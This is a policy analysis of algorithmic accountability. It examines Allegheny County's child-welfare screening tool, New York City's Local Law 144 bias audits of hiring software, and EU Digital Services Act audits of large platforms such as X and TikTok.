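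The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They sent 58% of the cases in the mandatory range for investigation before the launch and 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who never saw the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

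Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that people can protect families from a faulty score if they have the freedom and the information to disagree with it. That is fair, but this fault was easy to catch because the screeners could still open the original records and see the history that the tool had missed. If the inputs had been right but the model had weighted them wrongly, the screeners might have found nothing in the records to alert them.

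The screeners had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. A follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives some reason for concern, because less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked there before the tool. An override rate measured in the first year may therefore fall as experienced staff leave.

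The screeners also had less reassuring reasons to distrust the tool. The county's research summary describes interviews and observations in which staff did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Some felt pressured to follow the score and thought the county discounted their feedback. The county has since promised better training and individual feedback on overrides.

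### The score alone, and staff with the score

Critics feared that, to save money, the county might one day let the tool decide by itself which children to investigate. The county's leaders said it had never done so. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had relied on the score alone from August 2016 to May 2018, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

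The county objected that some children's identity numbers in the data contained errors and that its own analysts used a different method to exclude families with open cases. It then supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, and the number of children in the analysis fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

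| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, but the size of the gap between Black and white children depends on how the researchers defined a decision by the score alone. They assumed that every score of 15 or above would lead to an investigation. That would have meant investigating 58% of the children, well above the staff's rate. A county that wanted to save money would have set a higher threshold. Only 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children were in the mandatory range, a gap of 11.7 points. A purely automatic system would probably still have had a wider gap than the staff, but perhaps not 11 points wider.

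The table also shows that both sides can claim success on race because they make different comparisons. The researchers compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, and credited the staff with reducing the racial gap. The county credits the tool, comparing staff using it with staff before it was introduced, but in these data that comparison shows hardly any change.

Another result reversed completely. In the first analysis, the score alone was right about 51.0% of children and staff with the tool about 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier view and said they could draw no clear conclusion about which was more accurate. Since Dare and Gambrill had approved the tool on grounds of accuracy, it is awkward that a change in data cleaning can reverse a result of this kind. (Neither figure describes staff working without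 the tool, which is the comparison their approval relied on.)

### What happened to the families

A second evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince followed children for six months and added a comparison group of physical and sexual abuse allegations, which staff must investigate whatever the score. A change that also appears in this group probably has a cause other than the tool. The county became 20% less likely to open a case for services after investigating a discretionary report, but it also became 18.4% less likely to do so after a mandatory abuse investigation.

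The evaluators also found that fewer children were removed from their homes after an investigation. According to the county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the racial gap in removals may have disappeared. But the summary's table does not mark that result as statistically significant, and the period after the change included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

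The strongest figures on race in Allegheny come from a 2023 paper by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who also used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of their results, the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals among investigated children fell from 4.3 to 1.2. However sound its method, the study does not meet the definition of an audit, because Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool and Putnam-Hornstein belonged to it. The county nevertheless describes the study as independent in its summary of the second evaluation.

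Case openings and removals are also imperfect measures of child safety, because they are decisions by the authorities. A fall in removals could mean that children are safer or that the county is missing more danger. Injuries are a better measure, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found that it narrowed the racial gap in hospital admissions for child injuries by 56%. The trial supports the general approach, but it tested a different model in a different county. In 2024 Allegheny still listed evaluating the effect on child safety as a future task.

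Researchers could not have measured any of this before launch. To estimate a causal effect, they need to compare outcomes for similar families whose screeners saw a score with outcomes for those whose screeners did not, and those outcomes take months to appear. They also need a large sample. *Better Together?* (2025), which describes a field experiment with a similar tool, reports that 3% of investigated children in the county it studied went into foster care within 90 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 investigated children in each group.

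### Choices that were visible on paper

Auditors could examine other questions without waiting for years of use. In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published an outside audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, using data and documents they had requested from the county. They argued that the developers' technical choices amounted to policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, summarises three of their objections, which were that the tool judged people by association, collected too much data, and gave families no way to amend past records.

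The rule about the highest score illustrates the first objection. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, which is the mandatory range, and the scores were independent, a report about four children would have a 48% chance of reaching that range. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the real increase must be smaller, but larger families are still more likely to be flagged. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures, about 25% of children were in the mandatory category after the launch, and this rule is one likely reason.

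The auditors also objected to the use of data on mental health and addiction services, which often reveal a disability. HRDAG (2023) quotes their warning that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families. A parent who has recovered from an illness still can't remove the treatment from the county's records.

The county can answer part of this. Before the tool existed, screeners already had to review a family's records, and the county says they did not have time to make sense of all of them. The tool's second version, introduced in late 2018, stopped using public benefits as a predictor but added birth records. However, when screeners can use the records faster, it becomes more important that families can correct them. The county's 2024 research summary also does not list the ACLU audit in its references.

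An auditor could have raised all three objections before August 2016 from the list of inputs and the scoring rule. The public could have done so from March 2017, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*. *AI Mismatches* (2025) demonstrates this kind of early review by comparing the screening tool with Hello Baby, a risk model the county uses to offer families early support. For each system, the reviewer needs to know only what it predicts, what data it uses, and what staff will do with the prediction. A family wrongly flagged by Hello Baby may be offered help it doesn't need, while an error by the screening tool may lead to an investigation.

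### The tool in 2026

In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The page lists formal evaluations from 2018 and 2019 but none from 2025 or 2026. The data for the second impact evaluation end in March 2021, so the published results come from a period with earlier rules, and many of the staff may have changed since.

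*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. If Allegheny's screeners now behave the same way, the tool's effects will come mainly from the two ends of the scale, where the county has also set its defaults. An evaluation would then have to separate the score's influence from the default's, for instance by comparing families just above and just below the threshold of 18.

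## A yearly bias audit fixed by law: New York City's rules for hiring software

Allegheny County decided when to evaluate its screening tool and what to measure, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets both for employers that use certain kinds of hiring software. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, using a formula set by the city, and the employer must publish the results. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first to create a system of third-party audits for AI. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

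### Who has to do what

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. It applies at any stage of screening, but not to software that looks for people who haven't applied.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It therefore covers an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not one that uses the same software and gives the score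 30% and the interviews 35% each. The computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a formula is exempt if a manager chose both. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets these tests.

The auditor can't be anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, so these are contracted auditors. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

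An employer may use the tool only if its latest audit is no more than a year old. The employer must publish the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify applicants who live in the city, tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and explain how to request another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

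### The impact ratio

Auditors compare groups using the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's impact ratio is 15/20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

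Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although the rule is not the legal test for discrimination (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). In the example, the tool would have had to select eight more women to reach 0.8.

Local Law 144 does not require a tool to reach a ratio of 0.8 or any other minimum. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.25 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms this but notes that other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

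Auditors can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. They therefore avoid the problem of selective outcomes, which made the error rates in Amsterdam and Allegheny County so hard to interpret. But the ratio doesn't measure how often a tool misjudges applicants, so a tool that picked them by lottery would still have ratios close to 1.

The ratio also does not reflect sample size. If the tool had selected 20 of 100 men and 12 of 80 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With the original numbers, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than 1% of the time. In one of the city's own examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may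 omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this measure misses differences elsewhere in the range. For example, if half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not reveal.

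### Whose data the auditor uses

The rules normally require historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. A new user has no such records, so the rules make exceptions.

| The employer's situation | Data the audit may use | What the results reveal about this employer |
|---|---|---|
| It has never used the tool | Other employers' records, or test data | Nothing directly |
| It has too few records for a statistically significant audit | Records pooled from several employers, if it adds its own, or test data | Little or nothing |
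| It has enough records | Its own records, or pooled records that include them, but not test data | How the tool treated its applicants if it uses only its own records, but often very little if it pools them |

The audit before first use is therefore a prediction based on other organizations' applicants or on artificial ones. Later audits may not correct it. In one of the city's examples, an employment agency gets an audit based on test data and starts using the tool four months later. When that audit expires, the agency can rely on test data again if it still has too few records. The tool could then be in use for 20 months before any audit used data from real applicants.

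Even an employer with years of records can pool them with other employers' records. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.75 joins nine others of the same size, each of which selects 20% of men and 20% of women. The pooled rates are 20% for men and 19.5% for women, so the ratio is 0.975. All ten employers can publish this figure.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists at none of the employers. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to one employer, which selects half of each group, and 200 men and 800 women apply to another, which selects a tenth of each group. Together the employers select 42% of men and 18% of women, for a ratio of 0.43. The city's guidance makes this distortion more likely because it allows employers to pool data even if they are hiring for different types of jobs.

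The agency has not defined a "statistically significant" audit or set any requirements for test data. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, and they couldn't identify the type in the rest. Some auditors who used test data generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits didn't test the hiring tool.

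The yearly deadline applies to the audit, not the data. The guidance lets an auditor choose the period the data covers as long as the report explains any limits, and Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 audits that appeared to cover the same period as the previous year's. The audit rules also do not mention software updates, and without version numbers the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in results reflected a change in the tool.

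### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They leave out disability, age and pregnancy, which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. An auditor can add other tests, but the rules don't require employers to pay for them.

Auditors don't have to check whether the tool predicts good work. Without that check, the audit provides no evidence on whether the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which is a defence under federal law. A low impact ratio therefore doesn't establish that a tool is unlawful, and a tool with a high ratio may still be poor at predicting good work.

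The rules also don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur note. In Allegheny County, staff who saw a score often didn't follow it. Recruiters may do the same, and could still call back mostly men even if the tool ranks men and women equally. The audit also includes no figures for human recruiters working without the tool, so an applicant who reads a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether asking for a human reviewer would improve the odds.

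### What researchers found on employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search for audits by 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023. Searching as a job applicant might, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, a random sample drawn mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

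The other 253 were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it does, or might have obtained an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

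Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues explain that employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results. Fines for a full year of daily violations would total at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and publishing a low ratio would give the plaintiff useful evidence.

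The audits collected by Gerchick and colleagues are more like those collected by Wright's team than the main figures make them seem, because the first group counted audits and the second counted ratios. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, while 9 of the 386 ratios Wright's team counted were below 0.8. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

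Missing information makes both sets of results less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and these people do not enter the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants might all belong to the group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

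In the earlier example, the tool selected 120 of 800 women. If 200 more applicants were of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. The men's rate was 20%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.60. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the proportion fell to 28%.

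Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The auditors often struggled to get data, because the law binds the employer but the vendor usually holds the records. One auditor said it would be easy to select rows of data that produced "stellar results", though none admitted to doing so. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Some employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, which the rule on independence excludes.

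### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relies mainly on complaints, which people can make through its 311 information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

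The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, such as problems with the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. In its response, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so the sample couldn't include an employer that was required to publish an audit and didn't.

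The agency blamed limited resources, and agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These promises should improve the audits that employers publish, but they do much less about those that employers withhold. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, gives the same figures for the 32 companies.)

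New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. Illinois's human rights law has instead, since 1 January 2026, required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

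### Narrow audits and false reassurance

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue for narrow audits modelled on financial ones. Most of them worked for BABL AI, which sells bias audits under Local Law 144. In their "criterion audit", the auditor checks the system against a public list of conditions, each precise enough that the evidence shows whether the system meets it. Two auditors should then reach the same verdict, and readers can consult the list to see what the verdict means. The company may run the tests itself while the auditor checks the evidence. Lam and colleagues think this keeps auditors from judging their own testing.

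New York's experience supports part of this argument. Because every auditor had to use the same formula, Gerchick and colleagues could combine results from 11 auditing firms in one dataset. A fixed calculation is also easier to repeat and automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to automate the calculation. A broader audit, such as the yearly one that the EU requires of large online platforms, involves more judgement and is harder to compare from year to year. Some auditors also told Groves and colleagues that the law had made their clients think seriously about how they used AI.

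People can mistake a narrow audit for a general certificate of fairness. News outlets reported in 2023 that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even though the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. Critics call this "audit washing", and it can leave applicants worse informed than they would be without an audit.

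Something similar has happened with software that analyses DNA evidence in American criminal cases. Laboratories must test such software before using it in real cases, and a professional standard, ASB 018, describes how. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examined five laboratories' test reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant. The standard was meant to make laboratories restrict the software's use where testing had revealed failures, yet none of the reports set such limits. The wording allowed this because a laboratory could satisfy requirements to "address" or "consider" an issue with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, but the consequences may be serious because laboratories cite their compliance to persuade judges that the results are reliable enough for a jury to hear.

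ASB 018 went wrong by being vague about the tests themselves. New York's law specifies the arithmetic precisely, but it is loose about who must do it and on whose data, and it requires no action afterwards. Lam and colleagues also want accredited auditors and a clear verdict, neither of which the law requires. New York's record is therefore stronger evidence against the law itself than against narrow audits in general.

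Several changes could improve the law without broadening what the audit checks. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. The city could also require employers that pool their data to publish their own figures beside the pooled ones. Large employers that publish no audit could be required to declare that they use no covered tool. A false declaration would be a violation that the agency could investigate.

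## Yearly audits and checks before new features: large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Every year, auditors check whether the largest online platforms in the European Union comply with dozens of duties under the Digital Services Act, including some as broad as limiting harm to elections. These audits cover much more than New York's, in which auditors calculate one kind of ratio for one kind of software. The Act also requires these platforms to assess important new features before launching them.

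The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and can fine them. The list includes X, TikTok, Temu and Zalando, and the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These rules begin to apply four months after the Commission notifies a company.

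### From risk assessment to publication

| Duty | Article | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the service's systemic risks | 34(1) and 34(2) | When the duties begin, then at least yearly |
| Assess a new feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks | 34(1) | Before launch |
| Reduce the risks | 35(1) | Continuously |
| Undergo an independent audit | 37 | At least yearly |
| Respond to the auditor's recommendations | 37(6) | Within a month |
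| Publish the risk assessment, the audit and the response | 42(4) | Within three months of receiving the audit report |

Systemic risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, children and people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence. The platform has to consider how its design contributes to each, especially its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce these risks, such as changing an algorithm or checking users' ages.

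The public learns about platforms' risk assessments and audits late. X, formerly Twitter, sent the Commission its first risk assessment in September 2023, but the first round of audit reports came out more than a year later, in the last quarter of 2024.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The yearly audit checks a platform's compliance with the duties in the law itself (Article 37(1)(a)) and with any commitments it has made under voluntary codes of conduct (Article 37(1)(b)). X signed a code on illegal hate speech on 20 January 2025, and its auditor checked its compliance from that date. TikTok states that the code on disinformation has come under its Digital Services Act compliance programme since July 2025. Regulators and campaign groups may help to draft the codes, so the commitments are only partly self-imposed. But a platform that doesn't sign a code isn't audited against it.

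For each duty, the auditor can give one of three opinions. Under the Commission's audit rules, as reproduced on Eurlexa, a "positive" opinion means the auditor concludes with reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor has remarks about the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. "Negative" means the auditor concludes that the platform did not comply. The text on EUR-Lex describes reasonable assurance as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed any errors or omissions. An auditor who can't reach an opinion must explain why.

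A single negative opinion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 platforms failed overall in the 2025 reports, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. The rule alone would produce roughly this result. If an audit covered 75 duties, and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, 99% of platforms would fail. Readers therefore learn little from the overall opinion and have to look at the opinions on individual duties.

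### TikTok Lite: a feature launched too soon

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, as EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards* explains. According to Lacourt (2024), in *[EU] TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

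The Commission asked TikTok for information about its TikTok Lite Rewards programme on 17 April and opened formal proceedings on 22 April. It was concerned that the programme might be addictive, particularly for children, and that TikTok had launched it without properly assessing this risk. TikTok suspended the programme. On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got around the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The case took 105 days and was the first that the Commission closed under the Digital Services Act (EU Reporter, 2024). If TikTok breaks either commitment, the Commission can fine it.

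KPMG's first yearly audit report on TikTok came too late to help, as it is dated 9 September 2024, five weeks after the settlement. KPMG also gave no opinion on TikTok's risk assessment because the Commission was investigating it. Only the duty to assess a feature before launch could have kept the programme from users altogether.

But the settlement left that duty vague, because the Commission never had to rule on whether TikTok had broken the law or on what counts as a "critical impact". Auditors have avoided the question too. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audits and found that in at least three, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended clearer internal rules on when to assess a new feature. None of the three auditors named a launch that should have triggered an assessment, so each platform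 still largely decides for itself when one is needed.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, the AI chatbot built into its platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The concerns include sexually explicit images of people who had not consented. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that X acknowledged in its 2026 risk assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere rather than with Grok.

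### X's audits in 2024 and 2025

The consulting firm FTI carried out X's first audit between March and August 2024, and the accounting firm BDO carried out the second. The table below compares the results in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) with those in BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). (FTI listed one duty twice, and the table counts it once.)

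| Opinion on each duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 43 | 51, including those with comments |
| Positive with comments | 27 | Included above |
| Negative | 9 | 0 |
| No opinion, for lack of evidence | 2 | 0 |
| No opinion, because the Commission was investigating | 0 | 10 |
| Only the design of the process checked, because no case had arisen | Not listed separately | 14 |
| Total | 81 | 75 |

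FTI began with written questions, then read internal documents, interviewed managers and product lawyers, and tested parts of the service. The tests sometimes contradicted what X had told the auditors. For instance, X said its tool for reporting illegal content worked only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. X also treated some information as commercially or legally privileged, which limited the evidence FTI could collect.

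Some of FTI's positive opinions were about procedures that nobody had used. FTI passed X on all six duties it audited about giving regulators and approved researchers access to internal data, although nobody had yet requested access. BDO handled such cases better by listing them separately and explaining that it had checked only the design of the procedures.

The negative opinions included those on X's analysis of what drives its systemic risks and on its measures to reduce them. FTI wanted X to assess each recommender system separately and to measure whether its safeguards worked. X told the auditors that it had assessed data-related risks elsewhere, but did not provide the document.

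X fixed some small faults during the audit. It added five months of missing user numbers to a report and amended its instructions for handling researchers' requests. But it refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

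Of the nine duties on which FTI had given a negative opinion, BDO rated six as positive or positive with comments, including the protection of minors and the contents of X's transparency reports. BDO gave no opinion on the other three, which were deceptive design, the analysis of systemic risks and the measures to reduce them. X may have improved its compliance with the six duties, or BDO may have been more lenient than FTI. Someone would have to apply the same tests to both years to find out which.

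The change in X's results also helps to explain why KPMG found that negative opinions across all platforms fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG's percentages for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. When X's three negative opinions were replaced by no opinion, the average improved without any evidence that X had improved. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in presenting the system as a success.

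Progress looks smaller when measured by how platforms deal with risks. KPMG concluded that platforms' methods for assessing systemic risk had matured by 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate. Both could be right, because a company can improve its procedures and paperwork while still blaming most risks on "bad actors" who misuse the service.

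### What auditors and outside researchers can see

Outside researchers see less than contracted auditors, but they can collect evidence that the platform did not select.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted audit | Internal documents, staff's explanations, how systems work | The platform supplies most of the evidence |
| Test accounts | How the platform treats users who differ in one chosen detail | Automated accounts may not behave like real people |
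| Data donated by users | What real people saw | Volunteers may not be typical users |
| Public data, under Article 40(12) | Posts and other public content, in large quantities | It leaves out private messages and internal records |
| Internal data, under Article 40(4) | Data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them | Researchers need a regulator's approval, and the platform may ask the regulator to amend the request |

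A researcher might create two test accounts that differ only in stated age, play the same videos on both, and compare the recommendations. This can show that stated age caused a difference, which an interview with an engineer can't prove. The Commission's audit rules count checks of algorithmic systems as tests, so contracted auditors could do this too. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round audit reports, argues for using this kind of algorithmic auditing to strengthen compliance.

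A study of X's advertising repository shows the value of records from real users. Article 39 requires large platforms to maintain a searchable public repository of the advertisements they have shown, so that researchers and regulators can look for scams or illegal targeting. FTI gave X a positive opinion on the repository's contents. But when Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, searched it for a set of advertisements, roughly half were missing.

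Bouchaud had records of 31,362 advertisements shown to 151 X users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The repository was so hard to search that he could not look up all of them, so he drew two samples. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the first sample, which contained 12,175 advertisements from 20 large advertisers. One advertiser did not appear in the repository. Bouchaud found 5,768 (52.2%) of the other 19 advertisers' 11,045 advertisements. Including the missing advertiser's advertisements, which seems fairer, lowers the proportion to 47%.

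The second sample contained 250 advertisements chosen at random, of which 58% were in the repository. The margin of error is about six percentage points, too small to explain why so many were missing. The 151 users may not have been typical of X's users in France, let alone in the EU, so the exact proportion could differ among other users. Bouchaud's study was dated 8 May 2024, more than three months before FTI finished its audit.

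Researchers often can't get this kind of evidence from the platform itself. X charged researchers for access to public data in the autumn of 2023, and later restricted who could apply and how much they could download. KPMG found no negative opinions on data access in the 2025 audits, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was also failing to give researchers proper access. BDO recorded no requests for access to internal data at X up to June 2025, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for such access only that year.

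### Where the Commission and the auditors disagreed

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking three sets of rules. FTI had given a negative opinion on only one of them.

| Duty | FTI's opinion, 2024 | Commission's decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through the design of the service (Article 25(1)) | Negative | Breach |
| To provide a searchable, reliable advertising repository (Article 39) | Positive on its contents, positive with comments on the rest | Breach |
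| To give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both objected to deceptive design on X, but for partly different reasons. FTI objected that X had no proper process for finding manipulative features, while the Commission objected to a specific feature, the "verified" checkmark. The checkmark had once meant that Twitter had confirmed who an account belonged to, but X now offered it to paying subscribers.

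FTI's opinion on the repository did not fit its own evidence. The law requires a platform to let researchers' software query the repository through an application programming interface (API), but FTI got an error message when it tried this. FTI also found the search tool too difficult for the average user. It still gave a positive opinion with comments, which should mean that X had complied and needed only minor improvements.

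The Commission also ran its own tests. X's search tool made users wait 200 seconds for a report. When the testers bypassed the delay, the same report arrived within 15 seconds and contained no errors, so the wait was not technically necessary. A contracted auditor with access to X's engineers could have learned this by asking them why the tool was slow.

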